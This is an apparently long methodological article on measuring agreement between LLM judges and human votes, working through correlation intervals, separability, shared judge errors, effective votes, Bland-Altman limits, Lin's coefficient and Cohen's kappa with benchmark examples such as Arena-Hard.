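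They also object to fixed thresholds, such as calling any correlation above 0.8 high. In their data, Pearson's r was typically about 0.2 higher than Kendall's tau for the same pair of benchmarks, so one threshold can't suit both. They propose comparing a benchmark's correlation with those that other benchmarks achieve against the same reference. For judges, this would mean checking whether GPT-4 and Claude agree less than other pairs of judges do on the same answers. This largely controls for the range of quality, because every pair of judges rates the same models.

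### What nine models can establish

With few models, the coefficient itself is uncertain. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, give a standard formula for an approximate 95% interval. For Spearman's rho, it first calculates

*z* = arctanh(*ρ*) ± 1.96 × √(1 + *ρ*²/2) / √(*n* − 3),

where *n* is the number of models and arctanh is a function that stretches out values near 1. Applying the inverse function, tanh, to the two results gives the ends of the interval.

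For the nine models, arctanh(0.683) is 0.835. The margin is 1.96 × 1.11 / √6, or 0.889, so *z* runs from −0.054 to 1.723. Converting back gives an interval for rho from −0.05 to 0.94. If 20 models had produced the same rho, the interval would run from 0.30 to 0.88. Similar formulas exist for the other two coefficients:

| Coefficient | Value | 95% interval, 9 models | 95% interval, 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|
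| Pearson | 0.85 | 0.43 to 0.97 | 0.66 to 0.94 |
| Spearman | 0.68 | −0.05 to 0.94 | 0.30 to 0.88 |
| Kendall | 0.50 | −0.03 to 0.81 | 0.22 to 0.70 |

The result from nine models is therefore compatible with anything from no relationship to a near-perfect positive one between the two judges' rankings. Adding models improves precision slowly. With 100 models, the interval for a rho of 0.68 would still run from 0.55 to 0.78.

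These intervals are rough because the formulas assume scores that follow a bell curve and models drawn at random from a larger population, and Li and colleagues' nine models meet neither condition. Three are Claude 3 models and three come from OpenAI. Models from one family tend to rise and fall together when the judge changes, as the three Claude models did, so these nine probably provide less information than nine unrelated models would.

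### Uncertainty from the prompts and from the models

Published intervals for a correlation are often much narrower than these, usually because they cover a different source of uncertainty. The prompts and the evaluated models are separate samples, and changing either would change the coefficient.

The bootstrap is a common way to calculate an interval. A program draws 500 prompts at random from the 500 in Arena-Hard, putting each one back after drawing it, so some prompts appear more than once and others not at all. It recalculates every model's score on this set, then the correlation between the judges. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the correlations form the interval.

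The interval reflects the choice of prompts but not the choice of models, because every repetition uses the same models. To show how the correlation would change with a different list of models, the program has to resample the models too.

Deutsch and colleagues tested how much this matters. They took three collections of machine-written summaries, correlated an automatic metric with human scores, and calculated 95% intervals from half of the summarisation systems and half of the source texts. Then they checked how often the interval contained the correlation found in the other half:

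| Method | 58 systems | 16 systems | 25 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap over texts | 58% | 70% | 68% |
| Bootstrap over systems | 76% | 81% | 80% |
| Bootstrap over both | 82% | 98% | 94% |
| Formula | 72% | 87% | 85% |

Resampling only the texts, which correspond to prompts, did worst on all three. The test makes the methods look slightly worse than they are, because the correlation in the other half is also a noisy estimate, but this noise affects all four methods equally.

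The right interval depends on the claim. Resampling the prompts while treating the models as fixed can show whether GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus agree about these nine models. An interval for whether Claude could replace GPT-4 on next year's leaderboard has to allow for different models, and nine are too few for a useful answer.

### What a small p-value rules out

Papers often report a p-value with the coefficient. This is the probability of getting a correlation at least as far from zero if the two judges' rankings were unrelated. A small p-value is evidence that the rankings are associated, but not that they agree closely. If the models vary widely in quality, two judges that can only tell a strong model from a weak one would easily produce a small p-value.

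With 23 models, a tau of 0.30 is significant at the usual 5% level, even though it means the judges rank 35% of model pairs in opposite orders. The p-value therefore doesn't show whether one judge can replace the other.

A p-value can be large because few models were compared, even if the judges' rankings are related. With only nine Arena-Hard models, tau has a p-value of 0.075, just short of significance for that reason. Pearson's r, calculated from the same scores, has a p-value of about 0.004.

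### Two recent benchmarks with very high agreement

Newer judges often agree far more closely than GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did, at least in the published figures. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) measured how far AI assistants support their users' ability to make their own choices in *HumanAgencyBench*. The benchmark covers six behaviours, such as asking clarifying questions and correcting misinformation, with 500 test prompts for each. OpenAI's o3 was the main judge, and three other models also judged the answers of 20 evaluated models.

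On overall scores, Spearman's rho between o3's ranking and Claude 4 Sonnet's was 0.988, with an interval from 0.961 to 0.989. The lowest rho for any single behaviour, encouraging users to learn, was 0.914, also between o3 and Claude 4 Sonnet, with an interval from 0.868 to 0.943.

Sturgeon and colleagues calculated these intervals from 2,000 bootstrap samples of the prompts, keeping the 20 models fixed. For the same rho of 0.914, the formula that treats the models as a sample gives an interval of 0.76 to 0.97, almost three times as wide as their interval. Nearly all of the published interval for the overall score is below the estimate of 0.988. This is normal for very high correlations, because resampling adds noise to the scores, which usually lowers the correlation.

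Scores vary widely across the full benchmark of 25 models, with averages from 18.2% to 54.6% and scores for keeping social boundaries with users from 9.2% to 93.5%. The standard error of a model's score on one behaviour is mostly below 2.1 points, so most pairs of models are easy to put in order. On encouraging learning, however, six of the 25 models score between 31.1% and 32.8%, which may partly explain the lower rho. This behaviour may also be harder to judge, since o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed least about it on individual answers.

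Pires, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Magis-Bench*, had four judges score 23 models on 74 questions from Brazilian examinations for becoming a court judge. They summarise the agreement with Kendall's W, which measures how well any number of rankings agree. W is based on the total of the ranks each model received. It is the sum of the squared distances of these totals from their average, divided by the largest value that sum could have. It runs from 0, when the judges' preferences cancel out and the totals are all equal, to 1, when the judges agree completely.

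For the nine Arena-Hard models and two judges, the rank sums in GPT-4's order are 2, 4, 6, 8, 14, 14, 14, 13 and 15, with an average of 10. The squared distances from that average add up to 202 and the maximum is 240, so W is 0.84. With two judges, W equals (1 + *ρ*)/2, so a W of 0.84 represents the same agreement as a rho of 0.68. Random rankings would give a W of about 0.5 for two judges and 0.25 for four, so W can't be read on the same scale as the other coefficients.

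The four judges on *Magis-Bench* had a W of 0.984, which corresponds to an average rho of 0.98 between pairs of judges. Their average tau was 0.913. Agreement is very high on all three measures, and the official marking guide that every judge received probably helped.

The models' average scores ranged from 1.82 out of 10 for the small Qwen3-8B to 6.97 for Gemini 3 Pro. For GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Opus as judges, tau is 0.913 over all 23 models. Calculated from the published scores for only the nine models in places 9 to 17, whose averages lie between 3.84 and 4.41, it is 0.51. Eight of the ten pairs that the two judges rank in opposite order are in this group. Pires and colleagues report a 95% interval more than a point wide for the leading model, so gaps of a few tenths in the middle of the table may well be noise. The other two reversed pairs both involve GPT-5.1, which ranked itself third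 and which Claude ranked fifth.

### Counting only the pairs that are clearly apart

Li and colleagues consider Spearman's rho unreliable for comparing benchmarks because it doesn't account for how uncertain each rank is. They instead use only the pairs of models that a reference ranking separates with confidence, meaning that the two models' 95% intervals don't overlap. A benchmark scores +1 for each of these pairs that it confidently puts in the same order, −1 for each that it confidently puts in the opposite order, and 0 for each where its own intervals overlap. Its final score is the average over these pairs.

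The reference was Chatbot Arena's human ranking of 20 models. Separability, in the last column, is the share of all model pairs that a benchmark separates with confidence. These figures are from April 2024, and those in the later paper differ slightly.

| Benchmark | Spearman's rho | Agreement on separated pairs | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 91.3% | 26.1% | 22.6% |
| AlpacaEval, corrected for length | 90.8% | 81.2% | 83.2% |
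| Arena-Hard | 94.1% | 89.1% | 87.4% |

Li and colleagues write in the text of their post that MT-Bench's agreement drops from 91.3% to 22.6%, but 22.6% is its separability. The correct figure for agreement is 26.1%.

Either way, the large drop comes from MT-Bench's wide intervals, not from putting most models in the wrong order. The intervals are wide because MT-Bench has far fewer verdicts per model than Arena-Hard. Chatbot Arena separates 85.8% of pairs and MT-Bench only 22.6%, so even with no mistakes MT-Bench could score no more than about 26%. It scored almost exactly that, so nearly every pair it separated was in the human order. The measure depends on precision as well as correct order, and a benchmark can improve its score just by adding prompts.

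The organisers of the machine translation conference had the opposite complaint about Spearman's rho. According to Mathur and colleagues, they replaced it with Pearson's r in 2014 because it penalised metrics too heavily for ordering nearly equal systems differently. Both complaints are fair, because rho counts matches and mismatches in full even when the order being matched is due to noise.

Li and colleagues' measure also works for two judges. With GPT-4 as the reference, its scores clearly separate 29 of the 36 pairs of Arena-Hard models. Claude's scores for these models have no published intervals, but if we assume ±2.5 points, Claude confidently agrees with GPT-4 on 24 of those 29 pairs, confidently disagrees on two and can't separate three. The score is (24 − 2)/29, or 0.76, compared with a tau of 0.50. The two confident disagreements are that Claude places GPT-4-0613 below Yi-34B and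 Starling-7B.

With Claude as the reference, the score would be 0.71, so a paper needs to name the reference judge. Under the overlap rule, two scores with intervals of 2 points either side must be more than 4 points apart to count as separated, even though a gap of about 2.8 would be significant if their errors were independent.

### Giving more weight to the top

All three coefficients can give a swap at the bottom of a leaderboard as much weight as one at the top, where most readers look. In 2008, Emine Yilmaz, Javed Aslam and Stephen Robertson proposed a version of Kendall's tau that corrects this, called AP correlation. For each model below first place on one judge's list, it uses the share of the models above it that the other judge also ranks above it. The coefficient is twice the average of these shares, minus 1.

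Suppose two judges rank nine models identically except that they swap one pair of neighbours. Tau is 0.94 wherever the pair is. AP correlation is 0.97 if the judges swap the last two models, but 0.75 if they swap the first two, because the model in second place has only one model above it and the judges disagree about the order of those two.

For the Arena-Hard scores, the shares going down GPT-4's list are 1 for places two to five, then 4/5, 4/6, 4/7 and 5/8. They average 0.83, which gives an AP correlation of 0.67. Going down Claude's list gives 0.68. Both are well above the tau of 0.50 because the judges agree on the first four places.

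A top-weighted coefficient suits a reader who wants to choose among the leading models, but it depends on fewer pairs, so a near-tie for first place can change it a lot. It would also be a poor choice for anyone interested in GPT-4-0613, whose fall from fifth place to last counts for less than in tau.

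## Why two judges that agree can both be wrong

Researchers often treat agreement between two judges as evidence that their ranking is correct. This is reasonable if the judges' errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't make the other more likely to be wrong.

Suppose GPT-4 and Claude each pick the better of two answers 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. They agree on 68% of pairs and are right on 64/68, or 94%, of those. Keeping only the pairs on which they agree cuts the error rate from 20% to 6% without any human labels. More judges would help further. By Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem, if voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the number of voters grows.

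A judge from another company also helps check for self-preference. Claude has no obvious reason to share GPT-4's self-preference, so if both rank an OpenAI model first, that bias is a less likely explanation.

The argument weakens when the judges make the same mistakes. Both may favour a confident tone, for example, or accept the same faulty proof. In this table each judge is still right 80% of the time, and only the overlap between their errors changes:

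| Pairs that both judges get wrong | Pairs on which they agree | Shared verdicts that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (independent errors) | 68% | 94% |
| 10% | 80% | 88% |
| 16% | 92% | 83% |
| 20% (identical errors) | 100% | 80% |

At a fixed accuracy, the more often the judges agree, the weaker their agreement is as evidence that they are right. In the last row they always agree, so the second judge adds no information.

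The agreement rate alone can't show which situation applies. Two judges that are each right 96% of the time and err independently would also agree on 92% of pairs, but their shared verdicts would be correct 99.8% of the time instead of 83%.

Shared errors distort rankings even more than they distort single verdicts. Averaging over hundreds of prompts removes most independent errors but leaves any bias that both judges have toward the same models.

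### What the judges' correlation implies about people

If we know how well judge A matches people, we can work out limits for judge B. Let *r*_AB be the correlation between the two judges' scores and *r*_AH the correlation between judge A's scores and people's. Judge B's correlation with people must then lie within

*r*_AB × *r*_AH ± √[(1 − *r*_AB²)(1 − *r*_AH²)].

If the two judges correlate at 0.95 and judge A correlates with people at 0.6, the product is 0.57 and the square-root term is 0.25. Judge B's correlation with people could therefore be anything from 0.32 to 0.82.

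The formula comes from geometry. If we subtract the mean from each list of scores, we can treat the list as an arrow, and the correlation between two lists is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. A's correlation of 0.95 with B is an angle of about 18 degrees, and its correlation of 0.6 with people is an angle of about 53 degrees. B's arrow must therefore be between 35 and 71 degrees from the arrow for people, which means B's correlation with people is between 0.32 and 0.82.

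The limits depend heavily on judge A's own match with people:

| Judge A's correlation with people | Possible range for judge B, if the judges correlate at 0.95 |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.72 to 0.99 |
| 0.6 | 0.32 to 0.82 |
| 0.3 | −0.01 to 0.58 |
| 0 | −0.31 to 0.31 |

If nobody has compared judge A with people, any row of the table could apply, and so could negative values, which the table leaves out. A correlation of 0.95 between the judges then guarantees nothing about how well either judge matches people.

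The same formula works for Spearman's rho, which is Pearson's r on ranks. For Kendall's tau, counting pairs gives narrower limits. Suppose the two judges order 5% of model pairs differently (a tau of 0.9), and judge A orders 20% of pairs differently from the human ranking (a tau of 0.6). Judge B differs from A on 5% of pairs, so it differs from the human ranking on between 15% and 25% of them, which gives a tau between 0.5 and 0.7. Two judges with a very high tau will therefore match people about equally well or badly.

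### How closely GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus matched human votes

For the Arena-Hard judges, the comparison with people exists. Li and colleagues compared the rankings from GPT-4-1106-preview and Claude 3 Opus with Chatbot Arena's human ranking:

| Compared with Chatbot Arena | GPT-4-1106-preview | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's rho | 94.2% | 77.0% |
| Agreement on confidently separated pairs | 89.1% | 66.7% |
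| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.07 | 0.17 |

Each column compares one judge with people, so neither 94.2% nor 77.0% is a correlation between GPT-4 and Claude. With these two values in the formula, the rho between the judges could be anything from 0.51 to 0.94 on the same models. The rho of 0.68 for the nine models with published scores from both judges falls in this range, although the comparison with people seems to have covered 20 models. That count fits the 83.7% of pairs that Li and colleagues report Claude clearly separated, because 20 models make 190 pairs and 159 of them is 83.7%.

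In the second row, where each pair is worth one point, a judge loses one point for leaving a pair unseparated and two for confidently reversing it. Human votes separated about 163 pairs, so Claude's lower score of 66.7% means that it lost about 54 points. Uncertainty alone can't explain this loss, because Claude left only 31 pairs unseparated, which accounts for at most 31 points. The other 23 or more must come from reversed pairs at two points each, so Claude confidently reversed at least 12. GPT-4 lost only about 18 points in total, so it can't have reversed more than nine.

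The Brier score measures whether a judge is confident about the right pairs. For each pair of models, Li and colleagues used the scores and their uncertainty to calculate the probability that the first model is better. They squared the difference between this probability and the human result, which is 1 if the first model ranks higher and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 when it is right and 0.81 when it is wrong, and always answering 50% gives an average of 0.25. MT-Bench scored 0.09 and AlpacaEval 0.11, so replacing GPT-4 with Claude moved Arena-Hard from the best of the three benchmarks to the worst.

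GPT-4 was therefore the better predictor of Arena votes in April 2024. The benchmark's design may have favored it, because OpenAI's models also rated the prompts during selection, a step that Li and colleagues warn could introduce bias. Correlating the two judges with each other would have shown that they differed, but only a comparison with human votes could show which was closer to people's preferences.

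### A test with 4,000 human votes

In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) tested whether a second company's judge makes a conclusion more trustworthy. They preregistered their hypotheses, prompt and analysis code, meaning they fixed them before requesting the verdicts for their main results.

Han and Kim used Chatbot Arena votes from April to July 2025. They kept single-question comparisons, or "battles", in which the user had chosen one of the answers, and took 4,000 battles between nine models. Five judges then compared each pair of answers in both orders, and if a judge's two verdicts differed, the result counted as a tie. Three of the judges were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and the other two were OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

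Earlier research had suggested that judges often disagree with people about single answers but still rank models much as people do. Han and Kim therefore predicted low agreement on verdicts and a median tau above 0.8 with the human ranking. Agreement on verdicts was indeed low, with a median Cohen's kappa of 0.22, but the median tau was only 0.67:

| Judge | Tau with the human ranking | Reversed pairs out of 36 |
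|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | 15 |

Taking the majority verdict of all five judges gave a tau of 0.78, lower than Haiku or Flash-Lite achieved alone.

The number of pairs each judge reverses also limits how much two judges can agree or disagree. Haiku and Flash-Lite each reverse the human order of two pairs, so they can differ on four at most, and their tau must be at least 0.78. Haiku and Luna must differ on at least 13 pairs, so their tau can't be above 0.28. A researcher with only Haiku and Luna would see that something was wrong but not which judge was at fault. Opus and Sonnet could in theory reverse the same six pairs and still have a tau of 1 with each other.

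Han and Kim then looked at conclusions about pairs of models, such as "model A is better than model B". Human votes gave a statistically significant winner for 23 pairs. A judge reached a conclusion on a pair if its own verdicts also gave a significant winner, and the conclusion counted as correct if the winner was the same. For the replication test, they used the three low-cost judges, one from each company:

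| Judge or judges | Correct conclusions | Share of the 23 pairs with a conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku alone | 22 of 23 | 100% |
| Flash-Lite alone | 22 of 23 | 100% |
| Luna alone | 7 of 14 | 61% |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite agree | 22 of 23 | 100% |
| Haiku and Luna agree | 7 of 8 | 35% |
| Flash-Lite and Luna agree | 7 of 8 | 35% |

On average, 80% of a single judge's conclusions were correct, compared with 90% of those that two judges reached. This supported the prediction that replication helps, but the whole gain came from removing Luna's mistakes. Someone who started with Luna would have gone from seven wrong conclusions to one by adding either of the other judges, but would have had only eight conclusions instead of Luna's 14. Someone who started with Haiku would have gained nothing by adding Flash-Lite, and would have lost most of their conclusions by adding Luna.

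Haiku and Flash-Lite were wrong about the same pair of models. Luna must have been wrong about that pair too, because it shares one wrong conclusion with each of them, and that conclusion can only be about this pair. Judges from three companies therefore agreed on a statistically significant result that contradicted the voters, and using any of them to check another would have seemed to confirm it.

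The judges also shared some milder preferences. All five scored the models from Mistral and Alibaba 3 to 19 percentage points lower than the voters did. The lower scores from Haiku and Flash-Lite may only reflect judges' common tendency to exaggerate quality differences, because voters also ranked the Mistral and Alibaba models below those of Google and OpenAI.

This is a small study, and its main result depends on Luna. Han and Kim ran Luna with its reasoning turned off, and can't tell whether the setting or the model caused its poor match with voters. Haiku also ran without reasoning and did well, so the setting doesn't hurt every judge. Han and Kim dropped a planned sixth judge after seeing the results for the Claude models, for what they call logistical reasons. Each battle has only one vote, and with nine models, random disagreement alone could have produced any of the five taus. The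 study didn't test replication between larger judges from different companies.

### Nine judges worth about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much judges' errors overlap. Nine judges from seven companies, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, read pairs of short texts and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the most common choice among 100 people. This reference contains little random noise, unlike a single Arena vote, though the people were often divided.

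For each judge, Kohli made a list of 1,000 items with a 1 for every error and a 0 for every correct answer, then calculated Pearson's r between each pair of lists. The average was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts such a correlation into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1) × average correlation],

where *k* is the number of judges. For nine judges this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same average correlation would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

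The formula also works for two judges. The errors of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a correlation of 0.588, so together the two judges were equivalent to 2/1.588 = 1.26 independent votes. Adding Claude to GPT-4o was therefore like adding about a quarter of an independent judge on this task.

If the nine judges had made independent errors, their majority verdict would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right on 72.0% of items, almost the same as the best single judge's 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

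Choosing judges from different companies helped very little. The average correlation between two models' errors was about 0.44 when they came from the same company and 0.39 when they came from different companies. The three highest correlations were all between models from different companies: Claude with Gemini, GPT-4o with Claude, and Mistral with DeepSeek. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456.

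One objection is that the items were often ambiguous. If 45 people choose one answer and 40 choose another, a judge that picks the second hasn't made much of a mistake, and several judges could easily do the same. Kohli checked this with the 179 items on which at least 80% of people agreed, and the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes. On RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses and the correct answers are fixed, they were worth 1.99 votes, even though their majority verdict was right 92.7% of the time. In all these tasks, judges choose from a few fixed labels, so their errors may overlap more or less when they score long answers.

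A small study of legal reasoning does use longer answers. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the facts of freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked it to reason about whether the state had violated the applicant's rights. Three senior law students and three LLM judges (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) compared its reasoning on 22 cases with the court's and rated from 1 to 5 how comprehensively it handled each of four legal steps.

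The judges agreed with each other much more than the students did. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.41 among the judges and 0.09 among the students. But each judge's scores had a Spearman correlation of only 0.16 to 0.33 with the students' average. For two of the three prompts tested, the judges scored the reasoning lowest on the third step, whether the state had a legitimate aim. The students found the reasoning weakest on the fourth step, whether the restriction was necessary in a democratic society.

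Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are reliable but not a valid substitute for people. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears. The students gave almost everything a 4 or 5, which leaves little variation for measuring agreement with alpha, and they were within one point of each other 87% of the time. Their average is also noisy. If we treat 0.09 as the reliability of one student's score, the average of three students has a reliability of 3 × 0.09 / (1 + 2 × 0.09) = 0.23. We would then expect even a judge that perfectly captured what the students had in common to correlate with their average at only about √0.23, or 0.48.

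The judges were also no more consistent than the students on conciseness, where their alpha was 0.08 and the students' was 0.11. Students and judges ranked the three prompts in the same order for comprehensiveness, so either group would have led to the same answer about which prompt worked best.

### When the votes may be the problem

A judge that disagrees with a human vote isn't necessarily wrong. The voter may have missed an error, clicked carelessly, or preferred a friendlier answer.

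Arena, the company that runs Chatbot Arena, found in *Self-Preference of AI Judges* (September 2026) that judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. According to Han and Kim's summary of the analysis, 12 models judged 1,460 English battles from 2026 and agreed with each other far more often than with the voters. Even when all 12 chose the same answer, the voter chose it only 60.6% of the time.

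How poorly this reflects on the judges depends on how consistent voters are. When two people compared the same MT-Bench answers in 2023, they agreed 81% of the time, excluding ties. If people vote independently, a single vote must then have matched the majority view between 81% and 89% of the time. If Arena's voters were as consistent, judges that always found the majority view should have matched far more than 60.6% of votes. But Arena's voters probably agree less often, because leading models in 2026 are much closer in quality than the models that wrote the MT-Bench answers. Collecting several votes on each battle would show how much of the gap comes from disagreement among voters.

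Han and Kim faced the same problem. In the 2,351 battles where Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite all picked a winner, all three disagreed with the voter 15.8% of the time. If their disagreements had been independent, this would have happened only 3.5% of the time. The gap may reflect shared errors, but noisy votes could also produce it. Suppose voters pick the worse answer at random a quarter of the time, and three judges each make independent errors 15% of the time. All three would then disagree with the voter in 15.6% of battles, while multiplying their separate disagreement rates would predict only 3.4%.

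Random noise mostly cancels out over the roughly 120 battles for each pair of models, and at that level the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion out of 23. Han and Kim consider this consistent with noise contributing substantially, but they can't separate noise from shared bias in their data, so they don't call the 15.8% evidence of shared judge error.

Taste is harder to deal with because more votes don't cancel it out. If most voters like flattering answers, extra votes will only confirm that flattering models are popular. The larger Claude judges matched voters less well than Haiku did. Han and Kim suggest, but didn't test, that this is because the larger judges give more weight to correctness and less to presentation. A low correlation with Arena votes is therefore a problem for a leaderboard meant to predict user preferences, but it may not be for one meant to measure accuracy.

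The voters' taste can't explain the judges' errors on RewardBench, where the questions have known answers. Those errors overlapped as much as the errors on the ambiguous items.

### Why more verdicts don't remove bias

Collecting more verdicts makes a judge's scores more precise, but not more accurate if the judge is biased. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, analysed this mathematically for verdicts with two outcomes, such as a win or a loss. They define a judge's bias for a model as the score that the model would get from unlimited verdicts minus its true score. Let *b* be the model's true win rate, *p* the share of its wins that the judge recognises and *q* the share of its losses that the judge recognises. Then

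bias = (1 − *q*)(1 − *b*) − (1 − *p*)*b*.

The first term is the losses the judge mistakes for wins, and the second is the wins it mistakes for losses. The formula does not include the number of verdicts.

If the bias were the same for every model, it would be mere leniency and the ranking would survive. In this invented example, it differs between two models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
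| True win rate | 60% | 64% |
| Wins that the judge recognises | 90% | 85% |
| Losses that the judge recognises | 70% | 80% |
| Verdicts that are correct | 82% | 83% |
| Win rate according to the judge | 66% | 62% |

The judge is about equally accurate for both models but ranks them in the wrong order. Increasing the number of prompts from 500 to 50,000 would only make the wrong order look more certain.

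Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge whose verdicts are correct 85% of the time can misstate a model's score by as much as 15 percentage points in either direction. Without further information about its errors, such a judge can be trusted to order two models only if they are more than 30 points apart. Leading models often differ by a few points at most, so ordering them reliably would require a judge that is right more than 99% of the time. These figures are for the worst case, and real judges usually do better.

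They also describe a case in which the judge reverses the ranking. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions, gets 80 right, and marks other models by comparing their answers with its own. Models A and B both get the same 80 right. Of the other 20, A gets 5 right and B gets 15, so their true scores are 85 and 95. The judge marks A's 15 errors as correct because it made the same errors, and gives A a score of 95. B shares only five of the judge's errors and scores 85. In this example, the better model scores lower because it disagrees with more of the judge's mistakes.

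A second judge with the same 20 wrong answers would give the same scores. The two judges' scores would have a correlation of 1 with each other and −1 with the truth over any number of models like A and B.

The problem persists with real models, though they overlap less neatly. Dorner and colleagues used the answers of Llama 3 70B, which were 79% correct, to score the ten best models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The resulting order was very different from the true one, though not fully reversed.

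Human labels can correct the bias. The usual method is to take a small sample of answers with both a human label and a judge's verdict, measure the average difference (judge minus human), and subtract it from the judge's score on a much larger set. If the judge gives model A a win rate of 66% overall and overstates it by 6 points on the sample, the corrected win rate is 60%. This removes the bias on average, but the small sample limits how precise the correction can be.

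Dorner and colleagues calculated how much human work the judge can save. If *ρ* is the correlation between its verdicts and the true outcomes for one model's answers, then even unlimited verdicts make each human label worth at most

1 / (1 − *ρ*²)

labels. For model A in the example above, *ρ* is 0.62, so 200 human labels combined with any number of verdicts would be about as precise as 325 human labels alone.

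They also prove that this factor can't exceed 2 when the judge's verdicts are correct no more often than the evaluated model's answers. This is likely with new models that are better than the judge. In tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, the factor was below 2 in almost every case. The exception was Llama 2 7B, which is far weaker than the judges scoring it. The limit also doesn't apply to tasks where recognising a good answer is much easier than producing one.

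## Reporting the check and deciding what it supports

A correlation coefficient doesn't show how many points separate the judges' scores, which models they rank differently, or how often they agree on individual answers. Researchers can calculate all three from the verdicts they already have. To find out whether either judge is right, they need human labels, and the number of labels depends on the decision they are making.

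### How far apart the scores are

In 1986, the statisticians Martin Bland and Douglas Altman described a simple way to compare two medical instruments that measure the same thing. It works for judges too. For each model, subtract one judge's score from the other's, then find the mean of these differences and their standard deviation, *s*. The limits of agreement are

mean difference ± 1.96 × *s*.

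If the differences follow a bell curve, about 95% of them fall between the limits.

Li and colleagues scored nine models with both judges on Arena-Hard. Claude 3 Opus's score minus GPT-4's ranges from −7.3 to +23.5, with a mean of 11.2. The squared distances from that mean add up to 821.3. Dividing by 8, one less than the number of models, gives 102.7, so the standard deviation *s* is 10.1. The limits of agreement are 11.2 ± 19.9, or −8.7 to +31.0. A model that scores 40 with GPT-4 could therefore score from about 31 to 71 with Claude, even though Pearson's r is 0.85.

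With nine models, each limit could be off by about 14 points. Bland and Altman also advised plotting each difference against the average of the two scores, because a single pair of limits is misleading if the difference changes with the average. This is likely near the ends of the win-rate scale, since a model at 95% can't gain another 31 points.

Lin's concordance coefficient, which Lawrence Lin proposed in 1989, puts the same information into one number:

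*ρ*_c = 2*s*_xy / [*s*_x² + *s*_y² + (*x̄* − *ȳ*)²].

Here *s*_xy is the covariance, the average product of the two judges' distances from their own means, and *s*_x² and *s*_y² are the variances of their scores. The coefficient equals 1 only if both judges give every model exactly the same score. For the nine models, the covariance is 246.1, the variances are 332.7 and 250.8, and the squared difference between the means is 124.9. So *ρ*_c = 492.2/708.4 = 0.69. (Dividing by eight instead of nine when calculating the variances and covariance gives 0.71.)

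Subtracting 11.2 from each of Claude's scores would raise Lin's coefficient from 0.69 to 0.84, almost as high as r, which is 0.85. Nearly all of the difference between Lin's coefficient and r therefore comes from the gap between the judges' averages. For the top four models alone, which both judges rank identically, r is 0.95 and Lin's coefficient is 0.57.

Lin's coefficient rises when the models vary more in quality, just as r does. The limits of agreement are easier to interpret because they are in score points.

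### Agreement on single verdicts

For verdicts that fall into categories, such as "A is better" and "B is better", the usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

*κ* = (*p*_o − *p*_e) / (1 − *p*_e),

where *p*_o is the share of verdicts on which the judges agree and *p*_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose GPT-4 prefers answer A in 50 of 100 comparisons, Claude prefers it in 60, and they agree on 80. By chance they would both pick A in 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of cases and both pick B in 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%, so *p*_e is 0.50. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.60.

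Kappa can be far lower than raw agreement. In *Reliability without Validity*, 21 judges agreed with human labels on MT-Bench 79 to 85% of the time, but their kappas ranged from 0.38 to 0.51. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, had 85.1% agreement and a kappa of 0.484.

The paper attributes this gap to chance agreement, which it puts at about one third because the labels are A, B and tie. But chance can't explain all of it, since 85% agreement with a chance level of one third would give a kappa of 0.78. Ties probably account for much of the rest. The raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them.

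An invented example shows how large this effect can be. People prefer A in 40% of comparisons, prefer B in 40% and call 20% a tie. The judge never calls a tie, picks A half the time, and matches people on 85% of the comparisons where they have a preference. Over all comparisons, it agrees with them 68% of the time. Agreement by chance would be 40%, so kappa is 0.47. Without the ties, kappa would be 0.70. Papers should therefore report both figures for the same comparisons and explain how they handled ties.

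The same correction reduces the 80% "soft agreement" between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to (0.80 − 0.52)/0.48 = 0.58, because random picks on the five-step scale would give 52%. Claude seldom used the extreme steps, which makes agreement by chance more likely. If it never used them and chose evenly among the other three, chance agreement would be 60% and the corrected figure 0.50.

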